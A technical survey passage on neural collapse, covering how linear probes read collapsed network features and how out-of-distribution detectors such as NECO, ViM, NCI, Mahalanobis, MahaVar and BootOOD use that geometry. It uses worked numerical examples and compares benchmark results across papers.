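The maximum is Δ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). For two equally common, normally distributed groups with the same covariance, no classifier, even a nonlinear one, is more accurate than this probe. Its accuracy is Φ(Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same direction as the number of examples grows. In the subtype example, Δ is 0.02/0.005 = 4, which gives an accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%.

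The probe points along the difference of the means only if that difference is an eigenvector of Σ_W, as it is when the noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise the two directions can be very different. Suppose that two groups differ by 0.1 along one axis, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 0.02 along another, where the standard deviation is 0.005. The means differ mainly along the first axis, but Σ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) is (0.4, 800), which lies almost entirely along the second. A probe in that direction reaches 97.7% accuracy, while one along the difference of the means reaches 54%.

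Under exact collapse, Σ_W is zero for the trained classes and has no inverse. Any direction not orthogonal to the difference between two class means then separates those classes perfectly. A probe with a weight penalty learns the direction of that difference, because it gives the largest gap between the classes for weights of a given length. By NC3, the difference between the network's own weight vectors for the two classes points in the same direction.

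### What a small gap costs

A probe for the hidden subtypes needs large weights. For normally distributed groups, the formula gives the exact weights of the ideal logistic probe, and here the weight on the third axis is 0.02/0.005² = 800. The network's weight vectors in this example have length one, so a penalty on squared weights is 640,000 times as large for the probe as for a network weight vector.

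Such a penalty can ruin the probe. Galanti and colleagues fit their probes by ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty, with the solution

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀY,

where the rows of H are feature vectors and the rows of Y are labels. A large λ swamps HᵀH, and the probe turns towards the difference of the means. Suppose the features also vary along a fourth axis, with a standard deviation of one and no relation to the subtypes. In a sample of 100 examples, a chance correlation of 0.1 between that axis and the labels is ordinary. With labels of ±1, errors averaged over examples and λ = 0.01, the third axis contributes about ±0.01 to the probe's output and the fourth contributes noise of about 0.1. Accuracy falls to 54%. Without the penalty, the third axis would contribute ±0.8 and the probe would lose almost nothing.

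Rounding can also erase the gap. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in deep learning, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are 0.031 apart. If the third coordinate were centred on 5 instead of 0, most examples of both subtypes would round to exactly 5.

The number of labelled examples matters because fitting the probe means finding the right direction among many. If the noise is equal along 512 axes and the probe direction is the difference between two estimated group means, the expected accuracy with n examples is about Φ(2/√(1 + 128/n)). When the noise is unequal, fitting the probe also requires an estimate of Σ_W, and that estimate has no inverse unless there are more examples than features.

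| Setting | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ideal probe | 97.7% |
| New inputs shifted by 0.01 along the third axis | 75% |
| Third coordinate centred on 5 and stored in bfloat16 | 57% |
| Ridge penalty of 0.01, 100 examples, noisy fourth axis | 54% |
| 512 axes with equal noise, 20 examples | 77% |
| 512 axes with equal noise, 1,000 examples | 97% |

The shift in the second row is only 1% of the length of a class mean. It leaves the network's decisions unchanged but moves one subtype onto the probe's threshold.

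### Why accuracy on the trained label says little

Training separates the labeled classes by a wide margin in the features, so a probe for the trained label mostly relearns the network's last layer. It would reach 100% accuracy whether the two subtypes within a class shared a single point or lay 0.02 apart. High accuracy on the label therefore shows that the probe works and that the layer separates the trained classes, but not whether the layer preserves distinctions within them.

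The label can also make another property look readable when it isn't. Suppose an animal classifier has collapsed exactly on equal numbers of cats and horses, and that 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the horses are outdoors. A probe for "indoors" reaches 90% accuracy by labeling every cat indoors and every horse outdoors, so it is wrong about every outdoor cat. The features contain nothing about the setting beyond what the species implies. A test of whether features encode the setting itself has to use cats alone, half of them indoors and half outdoors.

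### Distinctions inside a trained class

Hui and colleagues tested how networks trained on coarse labels transfer to finer ones. They trained a small fully connected network to separate odd from even digits on 1,000 MNIST images, and a ResNet18 to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. They saved each network at different points in training, then fine-tuned every saved version on other images to recognise all ten digits or all eight kinds of object. Versions whose training features had collapsed more were less accurate on the finer task after fine-tuning.

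Fine-tuning changes every layer, so this does not measure what a probe could read. Hui and colleagues left out linear probing because it transferred much worse than fine-tuning. That is consistent with a loss of information in the last layer, but without figures we cannot tell how close the probes came to the ceilings of 20% and 25% that exact collapse would impose. The more collapsed versions had also trained for longer, which may have made them harder to retrain for reasons other than collapse.

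Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) give more direct evidence in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five unrelated pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet18 on the five labels until it showed NC1 and NC2. Under exact collapse, no probe could exceed 50% accuracy on the original ten classes. They reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, and split each pair into two clusters without using the original labels. A linear probe trained on the full features, with these clusters as labels, reached over 93% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, about as good as a ResNet18 trained on all ten labels.

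The original classes separated before the features grouped by coarse label, and the separation was still visible after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they split each class at random into two, giving 20 labels. The features first gathered into the ten original classes, and traces of that arrangement remained at the end of training. Yang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer separates clusters that share a label, though only for artificial data and a limited number of training steps.

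How well the original classes can still be told apart depends on which of them share a label. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 groups of five similar classes, and a ResNet18 trained with those groups as labels separated only some of the classes within them. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed but stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues formed the groups at random, the classes within them separated much better. A plausible reason is that a network can recognise crabs and lobsters by what they have in common, but needs different features to recognise a dog and an airplane even if both get the same label. This may help explain why Hui and colleagues, who grouped similar things, saw more harm.

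The result also depends on the architecture. DenseNet behaved like ResNet, but VGG showed no separation within the pairs, even early in training. The VGG evidence is based on average distances between features, which can easily miss a small gap. For example, with noise of 0.005 along each of 512 axes, the hidden subtypes are only 1.6% further apart in average squared distance than examples of the same subtype, yet an ideal probe still separates them with 97.7% accuracy. Settling whether the VGG features had lost the distinction would require a probe on those features.

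### New classes beside the old ones

Galanti and colleagues studied a different kind of transfer, where the probe must separate classes that were absent from training. They showed why collapse can help when labelled examples are scarce. A probe that assigns each input to the nearest class mean has to estimate those means from examples. With n examples, the expected squared error of each estimate is the class's variance divided by n. If a new class forms a tight cluster far from the others, even a single example gives a good enough estimate of its mean.

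Their bound makes this precise. For k new classes with n examples each, if V is the CDNV between the classes, the expected error of the nearest-mean probe is at most

16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n).

For five classes with five examples each, the bound is 77V, so it guarantees better-than-chance accuracy only if V is below about 0.01. If the features scatter equally in all directions, the 1 in the last bracket becomes 1 divided by the number of features. With 512 features, the bound then falls to about 13V.

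To explain why classes that the network never trained on should form tight clusters, the proof treats the classes themselves as random draws. If the training classes and new classes come from the same distribution, and the network keeps their means apart, tightness on many training classes carries over to new ones, just as accuracy on many training examples carries over to new examples. The guarantee gets stronger with more training classes. It does not cover subtypes of a trained class, because they are not independent draws.

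Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes, then fitted ridge probes to five new classes. Training on more classes made the new classes' clusters tighter and the probes more accurate. On Mini-ImageNet, the probe reached 58% accuracy with one example per class and 72% with five, where chance is 20%. The follow-up *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) found the same pattern.

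Neither result shows strict collapse on new classes. On most of the datasets, the CDNV was much larger for new classes than for training classes. The results also don't meet Hui and colleagues' definition of test collapse, because the bounds tighten only with more data, not with longer training. Stopping early raised five-example accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 72.4% to 74.7% when Galanti and colleagues chose a network from the first 60 epochs by its accuracy on held-out images of the training classes.

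More recent work makes the same distinction between finer and new classes. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between collapse and transfer from coarse to fine labels, but finds collapse in the last layer compatible with strong transfer from large datasets to smaller ones. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies networks trained without labels, and requires tight clusters only along the directions that matter for the decision. This is consistent with Fisher's ratio, in which only the variance along w counts, so a class can be widely scattered in every other direction without harming a probe that already has the right weights.

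### The tunnel effect

Collapse can also occur in earlier layers, so it matters which layer is probed. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, fitted probes to every layer of fully connected, VGG and ResNet image classifiers. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh layer predicted the trained labels with more than 98% of the final accuracy. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. Inside the tunnel, each class's features drew together, the class means moved apart, and the number of dimensions the features occupied fell to about ten, the number of classes.

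They then fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, which the networks had not seen. In most experiments, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and adding layers to a fully connected network only lengthened its tunnel.

The drop in dimensions does not by itself show that the information is gone. Masarczyk and colleagues counted a direction only if its variance was at least a thousandth of the largest. In the hidden-subtype example, the variance along the third axis is a quarter of that threshold, so their count would be two and would leave out the only direction that separates the subtypes. The decline in probe accuracy is better evidence of lost information, though part of the decline may reflect how hard it is to fit a probe to directions with little variance.

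In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used 8,604 probes on 64 image classifiers to test how general the effect is. For each network, they measured what share of the best layer's probe accuracy on other datasets remained at the last layer before the classifier. The share was below 80% in 39 networks and at least 95% in four. The number of training classes influenced it most. With the number of training images fixed at 10,000, networks trained on 100 classes had much weaker tunnels than networks trained on ten. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share from 64% to 78%, and larger images also helped. Increasing a VGG's depth from 11 to 17 layers lowered the share from 89% to 69%.

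Most of the eight widely used ImageNet models that Harun and colleagues tested had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 models had weak ones. Masarczyk and colleagues had used only 32 by 32 pixel images and at most 100 classes, so their result probably does not apply to large pretrained models. Harun and colleagues also failed to reproduce their finding that the tunnel functions the same way whatever the task. Masarczyk and colleagues had trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and could swap the tunnels from the two stages with almost no loss of accuracy. When Harun and colleagues did the same with two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy on the first set fell from 64% to 38%.

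Both groups link the tunnel to collapse in intermediate layers. Harun and colleagues support this with two-dimensional plots in which the features of a network with a tunnel form compact clusters, but they don't report how probe accuracy varies with a measure of collapse such as NC1. The link is plausible, but the evidence for it is only that the tunnel and collapse appear together.

The tunnel seems to contradict the benefit that Galanti and colleagues found, since the probe has to separate new classes in both cases. The number of training classes probably explains much of the difference, because their bound needs many classes and the longest tunnels occur with few. The amount of labelled data for the probe may also matter. With five examples per class, tight clusters help more than fine detail that the probe could not learn to use, but with thousands of examples a probe can use that detail,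 so compression mostly does harm.

### Which layer to probe

Recent work extends the comparison of layers to large pretrained models. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 144,000 probes on 15 vision models and nine language models. It builds on a 2025 study by Skean and colleagues, in which middle layers of language models often outperformed the last one. Odonnat and colleagues probed the output of every step within each transformer layer, including attention, normalisation and the feedforward network.

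In the language models, the best place to probe was usually the normalisation step before the feedforward network, between 50% and 70% of the way through the model. Always probing that step at 60% depth raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points over the final layer's output. Probing the ordinary layer output at the same depth gained much less, and in one model it lost 1.1 points. However, in all but one model, choosing the best layer for the ordinary output helped at least as much as choosing the best step within the final layer, and choosing both together helped most. Part of the normalisation step's advantage could come from scale, since normalisation evens out vector lengths and a penalised probe is sensitive to them.

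In the vision models, probes most often worked best on the activations of the feedforward network inside the last layer. These activations usually have more dimensions than the layer's output, which may explain some of their advantage. Middle layers became more useful as the images differed more from the training data. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones, the best depth moved towards earlier layers. In a separate test, they fine-tuned a model on the probe's task, and accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers.

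None of this measures neural collapse. Language models keep most of their variance within tokens, and probes may work less well on their last layers simply because those layers specialise in predicting the next token. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) matches the features of vision models to recordings of brain activity, and found that adding a trainable linear map helped much more at middle layers than at the last one. The paper attributes this to "severe semantic collapse" in the last layer, but a small gain from a linear map is also only indirect evidence of collapse.

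The last layer is the place to read the trained label. For any other property, it is better to fit a probe at every layer and pick the one that does best on validation examples. The layer where accuracy on the trained label levels off, which Masarczyk and colleagues used to locate the tunnel, can be too late for other properties. In one 17-layer VGG that Harun and colleagues trained, the label probe reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets had been falling since layer 9. If there is only time to probe one location in a language model, the normalisation step at 60% depth is a reasonable default.

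The final accuracy must be measured on examples that were not used to choose the layer. With 200 test examples and a yes-or-no property, the best of 100 independent probes that guess at random would score about 59%. Odonnat and colleagues selected their best-location results by test accuracy and therefore describe them as upper bounds.

### Controls for success and failure

A probe may be accurate because it reads something correlated with the property. The first alternative to rule out is the class the network was trained to predict. The baseline should therefore be the accuracy achievable from the network's predicted class alone, and the test set should balance the property within each class. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled probe labels, including the choice of layer, shows how much accuracy the search produces by chance. A probe on an untrained network with the same architecture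 provides another baseline. If it does equally well, the property was easy to read from the input, and the result shows little about what the network learned.

A probe's failure needs to be interpreted as carefully as its success, because a weak probe and a fully collapsed layer both produce accuracy near chance. The probe should be trained on examples that the network did not train on, with activations stored in 32-bit precision. Researchers should rescale the features before fitting the probe and try a wide range of regularization penalties, including very small ones. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, as Odonnat and colleagues did for their vision models, helps only if the small difference to be detected lies along a single coordinate. A difference spread over many coordinates requires rescaling along the principal directions of the covariance, which also magnifies noise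 when examples are few. If accuracy is still rising with more examples, the probe has not reached its limit.

Researchers can measure how small a difference the probe can detect by planting one. They add a fixed vector of known length to the activations of a random half of the examples, then fit the probe to tell the halves apart. Repeating this with shorter vectors, in several directions of the residual subspace, gives the smallest detectable gap. If the probe detects planted gaps of 0.02 but fails on the real property, any linear difference in those directions is probably smaller than 0.02. If it misses planted gaps of that size, its failure on the real property does not rule out subtypes like the ones in the example.

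## How do detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the collapsed geometry?

If the features of familiar inputs gather near a few points in a small subspace, an input whose features lie elsewhere is probably unfamiliar. Several detectors use this idea with different measures, such as length in the residual subspace, distance from the nearest class mean, or poor alignment with every class. Most are post-hoc, meaning they score the features of a finished network without retraining it.

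Neural collapse describes only training inputs, so each detector also relies on an assumption about where the network maps unfamiliar ones. Four inputs to the three-class network from the start of the report illustrate these assumptions. The network's class means have length one and lie in the plane of the first two axes, and the third axis is the residual subspace.

- Input A is familiar. Its features are (1, 0, 0.1), close to the mean of class 1.
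- Input B is unfamiliar and lies mostly along the residual axis, at (0.3, 0, 1).
- Input C is unfamiliar, but the network maps it to (0.9, 0, 0.1), close to the mean of class 1.
- Input D is unfamiliar and lies at (−0.5, 0, 0), halfway between the means of classes 2 and 3.

### Length inside the subspace

The detector in *NECO* computes the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the subspace of familiar inputs:

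NECO(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖.

P projects onto the first d principal components of the training features, the directions in which they vary most. A high score means the input looks familiar. If P projects onto the plane of the class means, A scores 1/√1.01 = 0.995 and B scores 0.3/√1.09 = 0.29, so the detector separates them easily. But C scores 0.99, and D scores exactly 1, which is higher than the score of A, the familiar input.

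The assumption behind the score is a proposed fifth property of neural collapse, NC5, or ID/OOD orthogonality. As training goes on, the cosine between each class mean and the mean of the unfamiliar data is supposed to approach zero:

⟨μ_c, μ_OOD⟩ / (‖μ_c‖ ‖μ_OOD‖) → 0 for every class c.

*NECO* tested this on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as unfamiliar data. The average absolute cosine fell during training in both networks but ended much lower in the ViT. One reason may be that a ResNet's features come from a ReLU and are never negative, so two feature vectors are at right angles only if no feature is active in both.

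If P projects onto the span of the class means, NC5 implies that the mean of the unfamiliar data scores zero, because a vector orthogonal to every class mean has no component in their span. The published proof uses an unnecessary lemma that projection preserves orthogonality, which is false in general. For example, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are orthogonal, but both project to (1, 0, 0) on the plane of the first two coordinates.

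A more serious limitation is that NC5 concerns only the mean. Suppose a set of unfamiliar images splits evenly between three points, each 0.1 above one of the class means. Their average is (0, 0, 0.1), which is orthogonal to all three class means, so NC5 holds exactly. Yet every image scores 0.995, the same as A. The paper acknowledges that a zero score for the mean does not imply a zero score for each input, and hypothesises that unfamiliar inputs form a separate cluster at right angles to the simplex. Its measurements only partly support this, because the features of unfamiliar images stayed widely scattered while those of the trained classes collapsed.

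The score also depends on principal components finding the right subspace. They are the directions of greatest total variance, which includes variance within classes. In the earlier version of the three-class example where features had a variance of 4 along the third axis, that axis would be the first principal component, and B would score at least 0.96. This is a realistic concern, because the residual variance of Xu and Liu's ResNet50 kept growing during training.

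The subspace that worked best had many more dimensions than the class means require. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten class means span at most nine dimensions, the best d was 130 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 and 250 when they came from SVHN. The paper chose d separately for each unfamiliar dataset by minimising FPR95 on it, which is impossible without examples of the unfamiliar inputs. It reports that performance is fairly stable once d is large enough, and suggests keeping enough components to explain 90% of the training variance.

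For vision transformers, the published detector multiplies the share by the largest class score. The paper describes this as calibration, needed partly because 768 features are too few for a simplex of 1,000 classes. The multiplication also adds information that the share leaves out. D's largest class score is 0.25, so its product is 0.25, compared with 0.995 for A. C's product is 0.89, which is still close to A's.

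### Length outside the subspace

ViM (virtual-logit matching), which Haoqi Wang and three colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the absolute length of the part of h that P removes, ‖h − Ph‖. It multiplies this length by a constant and treats the result as the score of an extra class, "unfamiliar". The constant is the average largest class score on the training set divided by the average residual length there. A softmax then converts all the scores to probabilities, and the detector outputs the probability of the extra class.

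Suppose familiar inputs have a typical residual length of 0.1 and a largest score of 1, which makes the constant 10. A gets a score of 1 for the extra class and a 41% probability of being unfamiliar. B's residual length is 1, so its extra score is 10 and its probability is above 99.9%. C gets 42%, almost the same as A. D has no residual and gets 24%, so ViM rates it as more familiar than A.

ViM differs from NECO when an input has short features. An input at (0.03, 0, 0.1) points in the same direction as B and scores 0.29 on NECO. Its residual length is 0.1, like that of a familiar input, and ViM gives it a 48% probability of being unfamiliar.

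If collapse were so strong that training features had no residual at all, computing the constant would require dividing by zero. If the residuals were tiny, the constant would be huge. New images of familiar classes could then get high "unfamiliar" scores, because new images stay more scattered than training images, as Hui and colleagues found.

### Closeness to a particular class

Neither NECO nor ViM's residual length measures where an input lies within the class-mean subspace, so neither detects D. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, instead use how closely features align with the weight vectors. Under NC1 and NC3, familiar features should point along the weight vector of their own class. Liu and Qin found that features tend to cluster near the weight vectors even when collapse is incomplete, and that familiar features tend to lie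 further from the origin than unfamiliar ones.

Their detector, NCI, combines the two observations. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, write its score as

⟨(h − μ_G)/‖h − μ_G‖, w_ĉ⟩ + α‖h‖₁,

where ĉ is the class the network predicts, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values and α sets the weight of the length term. In the example, the first term is 0.995 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.99 for C, the same as the NECO scores. For D it is only 0.5, because D is 60 degrees from the nearest weight vector. NCI therefore catches an input halfway between two classes.

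The length term can counteract the first term. B's absolute values sum to 1.3 and A's to 1.1, so the length term favours the unfamiliar input here. In Kim and Yoon's tests, adding a filter for length raised the average AUROC of a ResNet-50 from 0.845 to 0.882, but it changed the results for two transformers by 0.002 or less. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their validation procedure set α to zero.

Mahalanobis distance also looks for a nearby class, but it takes into account how much familiar features vary in each direction. The detector that Kimin Lee and three colleagues proposed in 2018 computes

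d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

for each class and uses the smallest value. If features vary around their class means with variance 0.01 along every axis, the smallest distances are 1 for A, 149 for B, 2 for C and 75 for D. Familiar inputs would average 3, one for each axis, so C looks entirely ordinary.

### Inverting a covariance that shrinks to zero

Mahalanobis distance divides by the within-class variance in each direction. Under exact collapse that variance is zero, so the distance is undefined, even though tight clusters should make deviations easy to spot.

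The problem starts well before that. Suppose the training features have a variance of 0.01 in the plane of the class means but only 0.000001 along the third axis. A's deviation of 0.1 along that axis contributes 0.1²/0.000001 = 10,000 to its distance. D's distance is still 75, so the detector ranks A, a familiar input, as far more suspicious than D, an unfamiliar one. This can happen whenever new images vary in directions where training images hardly varied.

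Small variances are also hard to estimate. If sampling error or rounding adds 0.000001 to both estimates, the third axis contributes half as much to the distance, while the contribution of the other axes changes by only 0.01%.

The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every variance before inverting. Kim and Yoon add 0.001, which lowers A's distance to about 10 and leaves D's at 68, restoring the right order. But if all the variances are well below 0.001, the constant determines the result, and the distance is about 1,000 times the ordinary squared distance to the nearest class mean.

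This probably matters for Mahalanobis++, a 2025 version by Müller and Hein that first scales every feature vector to length one. The variances of such vectors add up to at most one, so across the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 they average less than 0.0005, which is half the constant that Kim and Yoon add. With that constant added, the covariance can have little influence in most directions. Consistent with this, ordinary squared distance did almost as well as Mahalanobis++ in Kim and Yoon's ImageNet tests, with an average AUROC of 0.874 against 0.878.

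### The spread of distances across classes

MahaVar adds a term to Mahalanobis++ that uses the distances to all the classes:

S(h) = −min_c d_c(h) + α · Var_c[d_c(h)],

where Var_c is the variance across classes and a high score means that the input looks familiar. Kim and Yoon had noticed that a familiar input is usually close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, which makes the variance high. The distances of unfamiliar inputs tend to be more even.

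The three-class example shows the effect with ordinary squared distances to the class means. A point on a class mean has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3, whose variance is 2. A point at (0, 0, 1) on the residual axis has squared distances of 2, 2 and 2, whose variance is zero.

In the ideal geometry, the variance term turns out to measure almost the same thing as NECO. Take a feature vector u of length one, with the overall mean at the origin and class means of length R. The squared distance to class c is 1 + R² − 2⟨u, μ_c⟩. Only the inner products vary between classes, and they add up to zero because the class means do. The variance is therefore the average of 4⟨u, μ_c⟩², and for a simplex this equals

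4R²ρ/(C − 1),

where ρ is the share of u's squared length that lies in the class-mean subspace. That is the square of the NECO score, if P projects onto exactly this subspace. Kim and Yoon derive the identity but don't make the comparison with NECO. It needs the distances to all the classes, which fits one of their results. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a variance term based on the 100 nearest classes brought no improvement, while one based on all 1,000 raised AUROC from 0.871 to 0.882.

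The table gives each score for the four inputs. The Mahalanobis column assumes a variance of 0.01 along every axis, and the last column uses ordinary squared distances after scaling the features to length one.

| Input | NECO | Residual length (ViM) | Alignment (NCI) | Nearest Mahalanobis distance | Variance term (MahaVar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 1 | 1.98 |
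| B, mostly residual | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 | 149 | 0.17 |
| C, near class 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 2 | 1.98 |
| D, between classes 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 75 | 2 |

MahaVar's variance term misses D, as NECO does, so MahaVar has to rely on its distance term for D. None of the scores separates C from A by a useful margin. If a network maps an unfamiliar input into a familiar cluster, no detector that reads only this layer can find it.

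Kim and Yoon also prove that familiar inputs have a higher variance than unfamiliar ones, but the proof requires the unfamiliar input to be nearly orthogonal to every class mean. With 1,000 classes, each cosine must be below about 0.03. They point out that the nearest distance already ranks such inputs correctly. A second result covers all unfamiliar inputs, but it requires familiar inputs to have no residual component.

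Both results also assume that every new familiar input is closer to its own class mean than half the distance between two class means. The nearest-mean rule would then never misclassify a familiar input, but the three ImageNet transformers in *NECO* misclassify 16% to 19% of familiar images. The weaker claim has better evidence, since familiar inputs had a higher average ρ than unfamiliar ones in all 22 combinations of network and dataset where the network had at least as many features as the dataset had classes.

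Unlike the working detector, the proofs also subtract the overall mean before scaling features to length one. When Kim and Yoon added this step to the detector, MahaVar's AUROC on the ResNet-50 fell from 0.882 to 0.853. They attribute the drop to the network's final ReLU, which makes all its features non-negative, but leave a fuller explanation to future work. The step made almost no difference on the two transformers.

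### Training on synthetic outliers

Input D is a plausible model of an unfamiliar image that resembles two known classes, such as an animal halfway between a cat and a dog. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, generate such cases during training. They mix the features of two training images from different classes,

h_mix = λh_i + (1 − λ)h_j,

with a random λ between 0 and 1, and treat the result as an unfamiliar input. If the features are at the vertices of a simplex with length m, the mixture has squared length

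m²[1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 − cos θ)],

where θ is the angle between two class means. An equal mixture is therefore always shorter than the originals. Its length is 0.5m with three classes, as for D, and 0.67m with ten, approaching 0.71m as the number of classes grows. Length should then separate familiar inputs from those in between, even though both lie in the class-mean subspace.

Wang and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier past zero error until its features have collapsed, which takes about 70 to 100 epochs. In a second stage of training, they add a small extra network that pulls the mixtures closer to the overall mean, and a penalty that turns them away from the class weight vectors. They then discard the extra network and apply a standard detection score to the classifier.

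The published algorithm scales each mixture to length one before applying the loss that should shorten it. If the overall mean is at the origin, every mixture is then at distance one from it, so this loss can have no effect. Removing the losses on distance lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by about 4%, so they evidently have some effect, but it may not be the one the geometric argument describes.

The results also don't support length as a general signal. On CIFAR-10, length was the best of five scores, with an AUROC of 0.924. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 0.431, worse than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of familiar CIFAR-100 features as clearly longer than unfamiliar ones, with little overlap. Wang and colleagues therefore report a different score for each dataset: length for CIFAR-10, the entropy of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-100, and the highest predicted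 probability for ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. They say they chose among the scores using validation data with only familiar images, but such data cannot show how well a score detects unfamiliar ones.

### Results on the same networks

In the broadest direct comparison, Kim and Yoon ran ViM, NCI, both Mahalanobis detectors and MahaVar on the same pretrained networks. They followed OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark that fixes the datasets and how to divide them. For ImageNet, the unfamiliar images come from five collections. SSB-Hard and NINCO, whose categories resemble familiar ones, count as "near", while iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O count as "far".

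The table gives the average AUROC and FPR95 over the five collections. It includes two scores that do not use collapse, the highest predicted probability and SCALE, which rescales each input's features by a factor computed from that input's activations.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.816 / 68% | 0.796 / 66% | 0.810 / 65% |
| SCALE | 0.904 / 38% | 0.636 / 88% | 0.686 / 72% |
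| NCI with length filter | 0.882 / 46% | 0.844 / 62% | 0.829 / 65% |
| ViM | 0.843 / 58% | 0.871 / 56% | 0.864 / 51% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.665 / 84% | 0.871 / 56% | 0.871 / 48% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.871 / 45% | 0.883 / 48% | 0.879 / 49% |
| MahaVar | 0.882 / 41% | 0.895 / 45% | 0.882 / 48% |

MahaVar is the most consistent of these detectors, but its advantage over Mahalanobis++ is small and almost disappears on the ViT-B, which has only 768 features for 1,000 classes. Scaling the features to length one matters far more on the ResNet-50, where it raises the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 0.205. The variance term alone does poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.599 and an average FPR95 of 89% across the three networks.

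The comparison may be unfair to ViM. Kim and Yoon limited its subspace to 256 dimensions, but 1,000 class means can span up to 999. ViM's residual therefore probably included part of the class-mean subspace.

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, MahaVar had the best average AUROC and FPR95 (0.838 and 68%), ahead of Mahalanobis++ (0.828 and 70%), NCI (0.814 and 78%) and ViM (0.792 and 78%). On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.911, slightly below the 0.918 of a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images. But on house numbers from SVHN, adding the variance term to Mahalanobis++ lowered AUROC from 0.902 to 0.852 and raised FPR95 from 60% to 84%.

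*NECO* compared its method with ViM and Mahalanobis distance on four ImageNet networks. The unfamiliar images came from Textures, iNaturalist, two scene datasets (SUN and Places365) and ImageNet-O, whose images were selected to be difficult for detectors.

| Detector | ViT-B | SwinV2-B | DeiT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class score | 0.930 / 33% | 0.768 / 67% | 0.759 / 68% | 0.695 / 78% |
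| NECO, share alone | 0.915 / 34% | 0.783 / 62% | 0.601 / 89% | 0.719 / 85% |
| NECO, share times largest score | 0.941 / 28% | 0.806 / 59% | 0.774 / 64% | 0.789 / 71% |
| ViM | 0.936 / 29% | 0.773 / 70% | 0.791 / 82% | 0.743 / 77% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.931 / 31% | 0.810 / 72% | 0.816 / 80% | 0.806 / 71% |

The full NECO score had the lowest FPR95 on the three transformers, but Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC on every network except the ViT. The share alone, the part that follows from NC5, was worse than the largest class score on the ViT and the DeiT. Much of NECO's success on these networks therefore comes from combining two signals that fail on different inputs. NECO's results on smaller datasets were stronger. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it averaged an AUROC of 0.913 and an FPR95 of 39%, compared with 0.900 and 46% for ViM and 0.858 and 63% for Mahalanobis distance.

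### Comparisons across papers

Apart from differences in tuning, rows within either table are comparable, but numbers from different tables are not. For example, on the five collections that Kim and Yoon used, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.940 and an FPR95 of 27% in *NECO*'s tests with its ViT, but 0.864 and 51% with Kim and Yoon's ViT-B. The two tests used different pretrained weights and ViM settings. The gap between ViM's results is several times larger than the gaps between the best detectors in either table, and neither paper tests both NECO and MahaVar, so NECO's higher numbers do not show that it is better than MahaVar.

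Even the columns within the second table are not fully comparable, because the ViT received images 384 pixels wide, while the SwinV2 and DeiT received images 224 pixels wide.

Wang and colleagues ran NECO alongside their own method, BootOOD, on ResNet-18 networks. Their main comparison uses the near collections. On CIFAR-10, BootOOD had an AUROC of 0.924 and a false-positive rate of 31%, compared with 0.915 and 37% for NECO. The difference in AUROC is smaller than NECO's standard deviation of 0.026 across three runs. On CIFAR-100, BootOOD had an AUROC of 0.831 and a false-positive rate of 51%, compared with 0.479 and 96% for NECO. In the original paper, NECO had an AUROC of 0.703 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The new test also included images from Tiny ImageNet, but a score below chance suggests that the implementation or the choice of d differed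 too.

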